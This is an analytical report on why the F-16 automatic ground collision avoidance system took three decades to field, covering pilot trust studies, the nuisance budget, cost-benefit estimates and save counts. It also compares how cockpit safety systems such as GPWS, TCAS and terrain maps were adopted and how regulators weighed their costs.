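The tests suggested that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, as a pilot would in the same situation. A timely one starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground, a margin called the nuisance budget. Pilots also allowed themselves more room when they were less sure of the situation, for instance in turbulence or poor visibility.

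The two conditions are linked, because a gentle recovery has to start earlier. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second (about 475 knots) would lose about 650 feet before levelling out if it could pull 5 g instantly. At 2 g it would lose about 2,500 feet and would have to start recovering more than four seconds sooner, when a fighter pilot would still think there was plenty of room.

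Light aircraft can't copy the F-16's solution, because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. But LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental system that could choose between several escape paths, and found few nuisance activations in 53 flights. If the aircraft can clear a hill by turning away, it doesn't need to climb so sharply. The flights also exposed critical software faults, and they totaled only 61 hours, which is far too few to measure a rate of one event in 1,000 hours.

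Sources describe the 1.5-second figure differently. According to Aviation Week, pilots pull up about 1.5 seconds before they would hit the ground. That can't be right for the dive above, because the aircraft would be only 600 feet up and would need 650 to recover. Niedober and colleagues put it at 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery, which fits the dive. They also treat the figure as a maximum, whereas a companion paper on the test pilots describes it as the fixed point at which the system acts.

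### How errors use up the 1.5 seconds

With perfect information, Auto-GCAS could wait until the last possible moment to act. Because real maps and sensors are slightly wrong, it has to act early enough to allow for their errors. If that allowance exceeds the 1.5-second budget, some recoveries will start while the pilot still thinks there is time.

Dividing an error in height by the rate of descent converts it to time. The table shows this conversion, using invented errors, for an aircraft flying at 800 feet per second. The aircraft descends at 400 feet per second in a 30-degree dive and at 80 feet per second in a descent of just under 6 degrees.

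| Source of error | Size | Time used in the steep dive | Time used in the shallow descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map shows the ground too low | 60 ft | 0.15 s | 0.75 s |
| Aircraft is lower than its sensors indicate | 40 ft | 0.10 s | 0.50 s |
| Recovery loses more height than predicted | 80 ft steep, 8 ft shallow | 0.20 s | 0.10 s |
| Delay in computers and controls | 0.2 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| **Total** | | **0.65 s** | **1.55 s** |

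The errors use less than half the budget in the steep dive but slightly exceed it in the shallow descent. Map errors therefore matter most in the gentle descents common in low-level flying. Adding the errors together overstates the likely total, since they will rarely all be at their worst at once. If the three height errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares reduces the shallow-descent total to about 1.1 seconds.

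The same arithmetic explains why the engineers automated the recovery. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. Even with perfect sensors, a warning would therefore have to come at least 2 seconds early, which is half a second sooner than the pilot would accept. With the errors in the steep dive, it would have to come 2.65 seconds early. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings.

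That conclusion holds for pilots who regularly fly within seconds of the ground, but not for airline crews, who almost never do. Their terrain systems can therefore warn much earlier and still sound only rarely.

The 1998 demonstration suggested that an automatic system could meet the standard. The test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at 520 to 560 knots, crossing ridges and rolling upside down to follow the ground down the far side, without a nuisance recovery. The pilot worked for the programme and had planned the route, so the test conditions were favourable. But the flying was close to what the Air Force needed, and the wider campaign included more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights.

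### What test pilots and engineers thought

Before the system entered service, researchers studied the people who had developed and tested it. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. The pilots had a median of two and a half years' experience with the programme. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

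Participants in both studies chose the level of automation they would be comfortable with, on a scale from 1, where the human does nearly everything, to 10, where the computer does everything and decides whether to tell the human. About 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, their most common guess was level 7, at 46%.

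This was a striking result for a profession that prizes being in control. In their interviews, pilots explained that the system didn't act sooner than they would have acted themselves. Lyons and colleagues, who also interviewed 15 test pilots, identified four main influences on their trust:

- **Few false or nuisance activations.** This mattered most.
- **Reliability.** Pilots had seen the system work in repeated tests.
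- **A familiar manoeuvre.** Rolling level and pulling 5 g is what pilots learn to do.
- **Advance notice.** The chevrons showed when a recovery was coming.

Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot, rather than a manager or an engineer, presented it. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers on the programme, and respect for the people who built the system had led some to trust it more before they flew it.

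To see how trust changed, the researchers gave participants a graph with a diagonal line representing calibrated trust. The 11 pilots who completed it mostly placed themselves below the line, on the distrustful side, at first. After gaining experience, they mostly placed themselves close to the line but still slightly below it. The engineers' trust changed in a similar way. Both groups called this slight distrust "healthy skepticism" and considered it part of their job.

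Some attitudes were less helpful. Several pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. Others had heard that it didn't work, based on a crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Some believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

These studies show that experienced people can accept an intervening system, but not how common that acceptance was. The participants had spent years on the programme, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. Skoog, who directed the 1998 tests, co-authored all three papers. The two papers on test pilots probably describe the same 15 people, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

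### What operational pilots thought

Ordinary squadron pilots were a better test, because they had not helped to build the system and could turn it off during operations. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), by Lyons, Ho and others, reported an online survey of 142 of them, a far larger group than the test pilots and about 29% of the 495 then flying with Auto-GCAS. Their trust depended on their own attitudes, on what they had learned about the system and on the situation. However, the pilots who cared most about the system may have been the most likely to answer.

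Some of the same researchers then began a longitudinal study, interviewing F-16 pilots as they gained experience with the system. In the first-year results, which Ho, Sadler and others published in 2017, pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, and news of the lives it had saved strengthened that trust. They tended to blame faults on the hardware rather than on the idea of an automatic recovery. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which removed one possible reason for switching the system off, the fear that colleagues would treat every rescue as proof of bad flying.

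### Does the system encourage riskier flying?

The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, but three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew. One said he was already more comfortable flying lower because of it.

The chevrons warn a pilot that a recovery is coming, which gives the pilot a chance to pull up first. But they also show how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment, so a pilot in a mock dogfight could use them to fly lower than an opponent would dare. Most pilots who tested whether the system worked as designed wanted the chevrons off by default, while most who tested its usefulness in operations wanted them on. In the 1998 demonstration, the pilot removed them for the low-level run to avoid distraction.

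Evidence from operational use is at most suggestive. Interviews in the first year of the longitudinal study again indicated that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. In a separate 2017 comparison, Lyons, Ho and others found that novice F-16 pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones but scored higher on a measure of potential complacency. The novices may have been more complacent about automation in general, and a questionnaire cannot show whether anyone flew lower.

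Measuring over-reliance would require records of how low pilots fly with and without the system, or with the chevrons on and off. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would compare pilots' heights with their usual ones. Without such measurements, over-reliance remains a plausible risk that nobody has shown to be common.

Riskier flying would have to be very common to cancel out the benefit of Auto-GCAS. If the system prevents 98% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would need to get into 50 times as many deadly situations for crashes to return to their old level. If it prevents only 75%, four times as many would be enough. Both figures assume that the system works as well in the new situations as in the old ones. A pilot who flies lower because of Auto-GCAS also faces risks that it doesn't address, such as hitting another aircraft, and is in more danger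 if it is switched off.

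## Automatic ground collision avoidance: why fielding took thirty years

By the autumn of 1998, Auto-GCAS was about 95% ready for production fighters, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying with it. The US Air Force was then losing four or five aircraft a year to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), but it had no funded programme to finish the system, and F-16 squadrons waited another 16 years for it.

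Engineers began work on the system in 1984. For the first half of the next thirty years, they lacked a good terrain map and then a complete design. After 1998, they mainly lacked someone willing to pay for the system.

### A side task on a test aircraft

The first version flew on a modified F-16 that the Air Force used to test several new technologies. It worked only in some flight conditions, and because it relied on a radar altimeter, it could not detect a mountain ahead. The airlines' first ground proximity warning systems had the same limitation. Niedober and colleagues explain that until 1997 the programme used Auto-GCAS only to support other tests, not as a main subject of research.

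Engineers added a digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, writes that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, and that the Air Force then halted the programme because of data on disoriented pilots flying into terrain. Niedober and colleagues describe development continuing on the test aircraft throughout this period. The two accounts could both be right if the Air Force gave up on fielding the system but let the team keep working. From 1992 the Air Force Safety Center also used the team to help investigate F-16 crashes, including the kind the system could have prevented.

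In 1996 the Air Force ran out of money for Auto-GCAS, and the team looked for partners abroad. Sweden, which was moving away from neutrality, agreed to share the cost. Its pilots routinely flew 100 feet above mountainous terrain, and its air force had about twice the American rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The partnership paid for the flights that measured the nuisance budget and then for the 1998 tests, the first programme devoted to Auto-GCAS.

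Four Swedish pilots flew the system and judged it very favourably. Air Combat Command, which runs the US fighter fleet, was drafting a formal requirement, and a senior officer predicted that the research would not be shelved. The command and the Pentagon's live-fire testing office evaluated Auto-GCAS again in 2000 and 2001, but still nobody funded production.

### The study without denominators

In May 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. That year Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, went to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to review the Auto-GCAS programme. He told Shapiro that the accident study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". It omitted the hours pilots had flown, so nobody could calculate the number of accidents per flight hour.

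An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an air force installs ground warnings in its fighters and compares a year before the change with a year long after it:

| | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes into the ground | 6 | 3 |
| Hours flown | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Crashes per 100,000 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Going by the crashes alone, the warnings halved the danger and a more expensive system seems unnecessary. But pilots also flew half as much, so each hour was as dangerous as before. (Three crashes are too few to establish a rate, and a real analysis would pool many years.)

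Without data on hours flown, it can also be hard to tell which kind of flying is more dangerous. If pilots have four crashes in 200,000 hours by day and two in 20,000 hours at night, the crash rate is five times higher at night, even though more crashes happen by day.

The omission was odd, because the Pentagon already measured its overall safety this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* reports that serious accidents across the US military fell from about 4.3 per 100,000 flying hours in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995. But the overall rate can fall even when one type of crash isn't becoming rarer. If one type had stayed at 0.5 per 100,000 hours throughout, its share of serious accidents would have risen from 12% to 33%.

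Mapes rechecked the accident reports and obtained the flying hours from an Air Force training division. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that Auto-GCAS addressed more than three quarters of the deaths.

Later figures from the laboratory consistently put CFIT at 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, but differ on its share of aircraft losses. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26%, while an earlier Air Force Research Laboratory article gives roughly half for F-16s. On either figure, CFIT causes a larger share of deaths than of losses, probably because pilots whose engines fail often have time to eject.

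### The business case and $2.5 million

Mapes presented his findings at a military safety summit in Florida less than a year after starting his review. The formal business case for the Defense Safety Oversight Council, a Pentagon body created in 2003, followed in 2005–06. It found that ground warnings had not reduced the CFIT rate and concluded that the services could not halve fighter accidents without Auto-GCAS. Leaders already had orders to meet that target, so the system became much harder to ignore.

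The council put in $2.5 million to start a new programme in 2006–07. The Air Force later expected Auto-GCAS to save more than $530 million by preventing the loss of at least 14 F-16s, or roughly $38 million each. The initial funding was about 7% of the value of one aircraft.

AFRL, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, then prepared the system for production. By autumn 2010 they had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. Real emergencies may differ from planned tests, but if those recoveries were a fair sample, the true failure rate was very probably below 1 in 550. The tests provided much stronger evidence than the 1998 programme had.

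Even then, the Air Force needed persuading. *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* (Mayer, 2010) quotes Gen. Donald Hoffman, then head of the command responsible for Air Force equipment, describing the project as a lesson in winning over perhaps "an unwilling customer". Since 1979, controlled flight into terrain had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people. Integrating the system into production aircraft took another four years.

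### What a dollar was supposed to save

Mapes calculated that every dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft. Another figure in circulation is $6.20.

The estimated returns of 65 to 1 and 6.2 to 1 probably differ because the calculations include different things. If the savings are the $530 million expected from F-16s, a return of 65 to 1 implies a total cost of about $8 million, which is hard to believe. *Aviation Safety Technologies*, a U.S. Department of Defense budget document, lists about $26 million for 2010 to 2012 alone, although that money could also go to other safety projects. With the same savings, a return of 6.2 to 1 implies a cost of about $85 million, which is more plausible for developing the system and fitting it to over 600 aircraft.

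The higher return makes more sense if it includes the F-22 and F-35, two newer fighters. Shapiro reports that adding them could raise the savings above $18 billion. At 65 to 1, that would imply a cost of about $277 million. But the $18 billion looks too high. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports the F-35 programme office's estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the F-35 fleet's life. If F-35s provided most of the savings, each collision would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2010 an Air Force general predicted that the newer fighters would save "hundreds of aircraft".

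Auto-GCAS was a good investment even at $6.20. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, concludes that the financial savings ultimately convinced the Pentagon. Its entry relies partly on FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS*, so the two sources are not independent. Still, the order of events fits NLR's conclusion, since the Air Force had known for decades that pilots were dying in ground collisions.

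### Which causes of delay mattered most

NLR notes that data storage was an obstacle in the 1980s. A map of an area 1,000 nautical miles square, with one height every 300 feet, contains about 410 million heights. At two bytes each, that is about 820 megabytes uncompressed, when a personal computer's hard disk typically held a few tens of megabytes. But the test aircraft had a usable map by 1992. In 1998 the test director still wanted faster processors, although the existing ones caused no trouble until the F-16 approached 800 knots.

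Older flight computers delayed installation on part of the fleet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AFRL concentrated on the F-16, F-22 and F-35 because computers already controlled their flight, so engineers could add Auto-GCAS largely as software. Many older F-16s had analogue flight controllers and needed a different solution. This explains why those aircraft received the system later, but not why the newer F-16s didn't receive it until 2014.

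Leaders also believed that fighter pilots would never accept a computer overriding them. They had some reason to, because test pilots in the 1990s at first insisted on being able to override every recovery. But test pilots and squadron pilots generally came to trust the automatic recovery, after engineers had spent years making it unobtrusive. The leaders may have been right about the crude 1984 version but wrong about the one that flew in 1998. By then they could have tested their belief by letting squadron pilots try the system.

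Limited funding and low priority therefore explain most of the delay after 1998. The period from 1998 to 2006 is the hardest to excuse, because engineers had solved the system's main technical problems but no service had committed to buying it.

F-16 losses to CFIT averaged 2.8 aircraft and 2.2 lives a year between 1979 and 2010. At that rate, a rough estimate of the losses from the eight-year delay is 22 aircraft and 18 lives. That is probably too high, because many older F-16s could not have used the system. Since 2014, Auto-GCAS has saved about one F-16 a year, which would put the loss at about eight aircraft.

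### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. There is one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one F-16 had two people on board. The head of Lockheed's Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, but it may be older.

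To confirm a save, investigators must decide what would have happened without the system. In one case Shapiro describes, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor repeatedly radioed "Two recover". When the aircraft pulled up, the instructor couldn't tell whether Auto-GCAS had acted or the student had woken. They found out after landing, from the head-up display recording.

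That counts as a clear save, because an unconscious pilot with less than four seconds left could not have recovered alone. Cases involving conscious pilots are harder to judge. The F-16 version helps because it acts so late that few pilots would have recovered without it.

The number of pilots saved is less certain than the number of aircraft. Up to 2010, CFIT accidents destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people, about 0.8 per aircraft. At that rate, 12 crashes would have killed nine or ten people, because some pilots would presumably have ejected. The official tally counts all 13 pilots as saved. This may be right, since an unconscious pilot can't eject, but the historical average suggests the true number could be lower.

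A count of saves also has the weakness that Mapes found in the old accident study. It cannot give the system's success rate without flying hours and the number of ground collisions that equipped aircraft still had. The Air Force had expected Auto-GCAS to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. The tally has passed the forecast for lives but has not yet reached the one for aircraft.

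### The disputed F-22 saves

The F-22 has a simpler version. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the system keeps the aircraft from descending through this "line in the sky", whatever the height of the ground below. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed accepts only the second:

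- **December 2016, Gulf of Mexico.** A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. The pilot recovered without an automatic manoeuvre.
- **June 2020, Alaska.** A disoriented pilot flying on instruments had rolled to 135 degrees, and the aircraft was diving at about 600 mph. The system pulled up, and the aircraft came within about 2,600 feet of the ground.
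- **March 2021, Pacific.** A pilot searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight entered a 42-degree dive at about 800 mph. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft descended to 1,730 feet.

Lockheed says its count came from a Pentagon safety office that reviewed accident reports and pilot interviews. The company could not do its usual analysis, because the F-22 version provides too little data. The Safety Center replies that it and the F-22 programme office reviewed all three incidents thoroughly.

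The 2016 incident is the weakest claim of the three. At that rate of descent, the pilot had almost ten seconds before reaching the water and might have noticed the problem in time. The Safety Center concluded that the pilot would probably have gone below a 1,000-foot floor or hit the water, and only the second would have been a crash. The alert may well have saved the pilot, but as a warning system. The 2021 claim is stronger because the aircraft was less than six seconds from the water on a straight path.

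Counting only the Alaska case brings the total to 14 pilots. If all three F-22 incidents were saves, it is 16.

### From the F-16 to the F-35

The F-35 got Auto-GCAS much faster. The programme began fielding it in 2019, about seven years ahead of plan. Lockheed Martin (2019) quotes an Air Force officer who credits the persistence of the laboratory, the test centre, the company and the programme office, along with the services and partner countries that kept the system in the programme. By then, Auto-GCAS had also saved F-16 pilots whose colleagues could talk about it, an advantage the engineers of 1998 had lacked.

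Coverage is still incomplete. In 2022, all of the Air Force's active F-22s and nearly all its F-35As had the system, but only about two thirds of its F-16s did. Lockheed had finished flight tests on older Air National Guard F-16s and expected to field the system on those jets in 2020. Israel is now buying it for its F-16s under a contract announced in December 2026 and worth tens of millions of dollars.

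### The mid-air version

Mid-air collisions are the second most common cause of F-16 losses, accounting for about 24%, an average of one aircraft a year. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto-ACAS) applies the same approach to them. It predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and turns or climbs away at the last possible moment, so pilots can still practise dogfighting at close range. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto-ICAS) combines Auto-ACAS with Auto-GCAS.

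AFRL showed in flight tests in 2017 that the combined system was suitable for operational use. But each aircraft has to know exactly where the other is, and the data link from the tests was not suitable for the fleet because squadrons need one that is encrypted and very fast.

The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025) reports a requirement of at least 20 position updates a second, and ideally 40. TCAS gets updates roughly once a second, and in that time two fighters closing at 800 feet per second get 800 feet nearer to each other. With 20 updates a second, they get 40 feet nearer between updates. Kevin Price, a programme manager at AFRL, said fighters could manoeuvre aggressively within 500 feet of each other without setting off the system unless they were going to collide.

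Both aircraft need the link, a requirement that made the first airline collision avoidance systems fail, but it should matter less for fighters. Mapes reports in *Fighter/Attack Midair Collision Prevention with the Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, a resolution for the Aerospace Medical Association, that 94% of fighter mid-air collisions are between "participating aircraft", meaning aircraft in the same flight or exercise. An air force could therefore get most of the benefit by equipping squadrons that train together, without waiting for all other aircraft to be equipped.

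The remaining obstacle looks much like the one Auto-GCAS faced after 1998. The Air Force Research Laboratory cites a Pentagon projection that by 2040, Auto-ICAS on the F-16 and F-35 alone would save eight pilots, 18 aircraft and $2.2 billion. But the laboratory still lacked a link it could field, and the safety council that had financed Auto-GCAS was no longer much help. *Military Aviation Is in a Tailspin*, by the US watchdog group POGO, cites a national commission's finding that the council lost top-level support and fizzled out.

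Britain has kept part of the work going by paying half the cost of a related system, Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction, which was in flight tests in California in July 2025. Britain had approached the laboratory because it wanted to reduce the risk of an F-35 hitting an airliner. This version leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot and has to work with civil aircraft, which do not share a data link with fighters.

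The F-35 programme office had by then deferred the system from Block 4, the aircraft's current package of upgrades, without setting a new date. Price said the office had nearly dropped the requirement, which would have ended his team's access to test aircraft. As of December 2026, neither the automatic system nor the manual one appears to have a public fielding date.

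## What sped and slowed adoption across the cockpit cases

Auto-GCAS was nearly ready in 1998 but didn't reach its first squadrons until 2014. Ground proximity warning went from a proposed rule to working equipment in two years. Device quality doesn't explain the difference, since early ground proximity warning systems gave unwanted alarms.

Disasters, mandates and budgets mostly determine whether a device gets into the aircraft. Unwanted alarms, training and clear rules about who has authority matter more for whether crews then leave it on and obey it. Most single-cause explanations fail because they fit only one of these stages.

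In the table, "full fitting" means the final legal deadline wherever a mandate existed.

| System | First working version | First use | Mandate | Full fitting | What triggered the decision | Champion | Main complaint | Change that answered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick pusher (Britain) | By 1964 | Mid-1960s | Condition of British approval | From delivery on new types | One-Eleven test crash, 1963 | Davies | Fear of false pushes | Indicators to isolate a faulty shaker, 1966 |
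| Airbus flight limits | 1987 | 1988 | None | Standard from the start | New aircraft design | Ziegler | Pilots can't overrule them | None: the limits stayed |
| MCAS | 2016 | 2017 | None | Standard from the start | Handling rules and new engines | None known | Repeated pushes from one bad sensor | Two sensors and one push per event, 2020 |
| GPWS (US) | By 1971 | Before the mandate, at some airlines | December 1974 | September 1976 | Series of airline crashes | Bateman | Unwanted warnings | Extra time to fix them, then better limits |
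| Terrain maps (TAWS, US) | Early 1990s | About 1996 | March 2000 | March 2005 | Cali crash, 1995 | Bateman | Cost and map errors | Cheaper version and free map updates |
| TCAS (US) | 1974 (forerunner) | 1988 trial | December 1987 | December 1993 | Cerritos collision, 1986 | Helms | Unnecessary climbs and descents | Software revisions from 1992 |
| ADS-B In (US) | By 2008 | Voluntary, mostly private aircraft | None as of early December 2026 | End of 2031 under the proposed deal | Washington collision, 2025 | NTSB and victims' families | Military security and cost | Special-mission exemption and portable receivers |
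| Auto-GCAS | 1998 (nearly complete) | 2014 | None | Still incomplete on F-16s in 2022 | 2003 order to halve accidents | Mapes and the test team | Interference with flying | Recovery only at the last moment |

### When a disaster makes a difference

A crash speeds adoption most when a device already exists but the people who would have to buy it have been refusing. Terrain maps are the best example. American Airlines didn't want "another box" until it lost an aircraft near Cali, and then it wanted the system within days. The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 killed almost as many people, but no collision warning system worked well enough to install at the time.

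Auto-GCAS fits this explanation worst. F-16s flew into the ground several times in a typical year, but most of these crashes killed no more than one pilot, and no single crash forced the Air Force to act. Publicity probably accounts for part of the difference. In the week that TWA flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing 230 people, 842 people died on American roads. According to Brookings (2016), none of the road accidents received national coverage, while the airliner became the year's top news story. Fighter crashes are like road accidents in that they kill few people at a time.

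### Do safety rules follow crashes?

Critics have long called the FAA a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people die. Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tested this claim against six disasters between 1988 and 1996, each of which killed more than 100 people. They counted the agency's new rules, inspections and penalties in the 12 months before and after each disaster, and gave more weight to activities that experts considered useful. Activity rose by 5% to 268% after the four disasters in the United States and fell by 10% to 12% after the two abroad.

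That supports the nickname, but 12 months is too short to judge rulemaking. One of the two disasters abroad was Cali, which best illustrates a rule following a disaster. It counts as neglected by the FAA under this measure because the terrain-map rule it led to came more than four years later.

*Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006) began with 137 events involving US airlines or US territory between 1988 and 2003. Six experts picked out 26 that might have changed policy, regulation or technology, and the researchers reduced these to 14 "milestones". They concluded that the resulting changes were reactive, but this conclusion was almost inevitable because they had chosen the accidents for their consequences. By their selection, about nine in ten events led to no change of that size, although many of those events were minor.

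Other work supports the view that crashes often change nothing. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes careful investigations that produce no change because of cost, delay or opposition, including some aviation inquiries. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes NTSB recommendations that stalled even as further crashes occurred.

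Birkland also warns that people use disasters to promote policies they already wanted, whether or not these address the cause. The response to the Colgan crash may be an example. Congress required airline co-pilots to have the licence that normally takes 1,500 flying hours, a requirement that was not among the NTSB's 25 new recommendations, according to The Air Current. Airlines had until 2019 to give pilots the stick-pusher training that the NTSB did recommend.

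Rules can also come before the accident they are meant to prevent. In April 2000 Congress ordered large cargo aircraft to carry TCAS, although none of the affected aircraft had been in a collision in US airspace. There had been warnings, including a 1999 near miss over Kansas in which crew members estimated that two cargo jets passed 50 to 100 feet apart. The Überlingen collision, which involved a cargo aircraft, came two years after the law. So a crash is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule. Crashes mainly speed up decisions about devices already developed.

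### How regulators value rare disasters

Under a series of presidential orders that began in 1978, the FAA normally has to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs. To do this, it assigns a dollar value to preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* illustrates the idea with 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current value at $14.2 million.

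In simplified form, a safeguard passes the test if

*N* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

where *N* is the number of accidents expected without it, *e* is the share it would prevent, *L* is the average loss per accident and *C* is the total cost.

Terrain maps easily passed the cost-benefit test. The FAA found four airline jet accidents in about 105 million flight hours that the maps would have prevented but the existing GPWS would not have. For airliners, including turboprops, it estimated benefits of $494 million and costs of $151 million.

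TCAS on cargo aircraft failed badly. The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) sets out the calculation:

1. Without the rule, the agency expected 0.5 collisions involving a cargo aircraft in 20 years. Its methods gave anything from 0.1 to 0.6, with an upper limit of 2.67.
2. It estimated that about 60% of such collisions would be with another cargo aircraft, 32% with a private aircraft and 9% with an airliner.
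3. At $3 million per life, a collision between two cargo aircraft would cost $22 million and one with an airliner $396.5 million.
4. Weighting these losses by their probability, and adding $1 million for damage on the ground, gave an expected loss of about $28 million.
5. Operators of 65% of the cargo fleet had already chosen to fit TCAS, so the agency credited the rule with only the remaining 35%, or about $10 million.
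6. The cost was about $118 million.

The FAA issued the rule anyway. It cited benefits it couldn't quantify, hundreds of supportive comments from pilots, and the order from Congress. Even at the upper limit of 2.67 collisions, the benefits would have been only $53 million. Updating only the value of a statistical life in the FAA's original estimate to today's figure would have put the benefits at about $39 million, still a third of the cost.

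Collisions with airliners are the least likely kind, but they account for more than 60% of the expected loss. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well, because such collisions have hardly ever happened. As flying becomes safer, regulators can also expect a new rule to prevent fewer accidents. Bill Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Claims Journal (2012) that the industry's extraordinary record might be the main reason the FAA couldn't act before accidents.

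The test has a reasonable purpose, since money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) compared the cost of federal safety rules with the number of deaths in each kind of transport. The rules cost $31 million per death on airlines and $150,000 per death in private cars. These figures count deaths that happened, not deaths prevented, so a very effective airline rule would raise the airline figure. But a ratio of about 200 to 1 suggests that some of the money would have saved more lives on the roads.

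The Cato Institute (2020) goes further and argues that expensive air safety rules can kill people, because higher fares push travellers into cars. This is possible in principle, since driving was roughly 250 times as deadly per mile as flying in Waycaster's data. But it is a weak objection to the devices discussed here, because recovering the whole $151 million cost of terrain maps over ten years would have added less than three cents to a 1,000-mile trip at the traffic levels of those years.

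More seriously, the test gives more weight to costs, which are easy to count, than to benefits that nobody can estimate in advance. The FAA rejected broader use of flight recorders in 2013 partly because it could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save. The Air Current also cites research by two former federal officials, who found that agencies rarely check their estimates after a rule takes effect.

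Congress can bypass the test by ordering a rule directly. That helps explain why collision warnings, which prevent very rare accidents, have depended so much on legislation. But lawmakers who skip the analysis may miss practical problems it would have revealed.

### Mandates, cost and technical readiness

Of the cockpit cases, TCAS best supports the idea that legal requirements speed adoption. Six years after the FAA chose the design, nobody had to install it. Congress then set a deadline, and airlines equipped the fleet. The Airbus limits and MCAS fit this explanation worst, because no law required either. Both came with a new aircraft, so airlines never had to decide separately whether to buy them.

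Terrain maps fall between these cases. By mid-1999, before the final rule, US airlines had fitted or ordered them for 59% of their jets but only 11% of their turboprops. The large airlines had mostly decided for themselves, so the mandate mattered more for the smaller ones. The original GPWS had also reached small aircraft slowly. The FAA required it on large jets in 1974 but not on all turboprops with ten or more seats until 1992, because it had assumed turboprops could climb away from danger more easily. Later accident studies showed that many turboprop crashes were preventable.

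Cost best explains why small operators resisted. USA Jet Airlines, a cargo carrier, complained that TCAS and terrain warnings would cost it a total of $375,000 per aircraft, and that it had seen no sign its industry needed them. The FAA calculated that the TCAS rule would cost seven small firms more than 10% of their annual revenue and might put some of them out of business. It allowed smaller aircraft to use a simpler terrain warning system, which saved private operators well over $200 million. The business aviation association, NBAA (2000), still objected that the terrain warning rule ignored its members' excellent safety record.

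Auto-GCAS is the hardest case to explain by cost, because restarting the programme cost a small fraction of the price of one F-16. MCAS is also hard to explain this way, since comparing its two existing sensors would have cost Boeing very little.

Technical problems explain the early history of TCAS well, since the first designs couldn't cope with busy airspace, but they are a poor explanation for the long delay to Auto-GCAS after 1998. Regulators also sometimes acted before a product was finished. The FAA, for example, required GPWS before manufacturers had made its warnings reliable.

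### Champions and evidence

The stick pusher is the best evidence that a champion matters, because Davies could keep an aircraft off the British register. The requirement to fit one on the 727 seems to have ended soon after he retired. Bateman was at least as persistent and had a better product, but most airlines ignored his terrain maps until the Cali crash. Skoog's team had flown a nearly complete Auto-GCAS in 1998 and couldn't get it funded. A champion without authority or money can keep a project alive for years, but someone else has to decide to buy the result.

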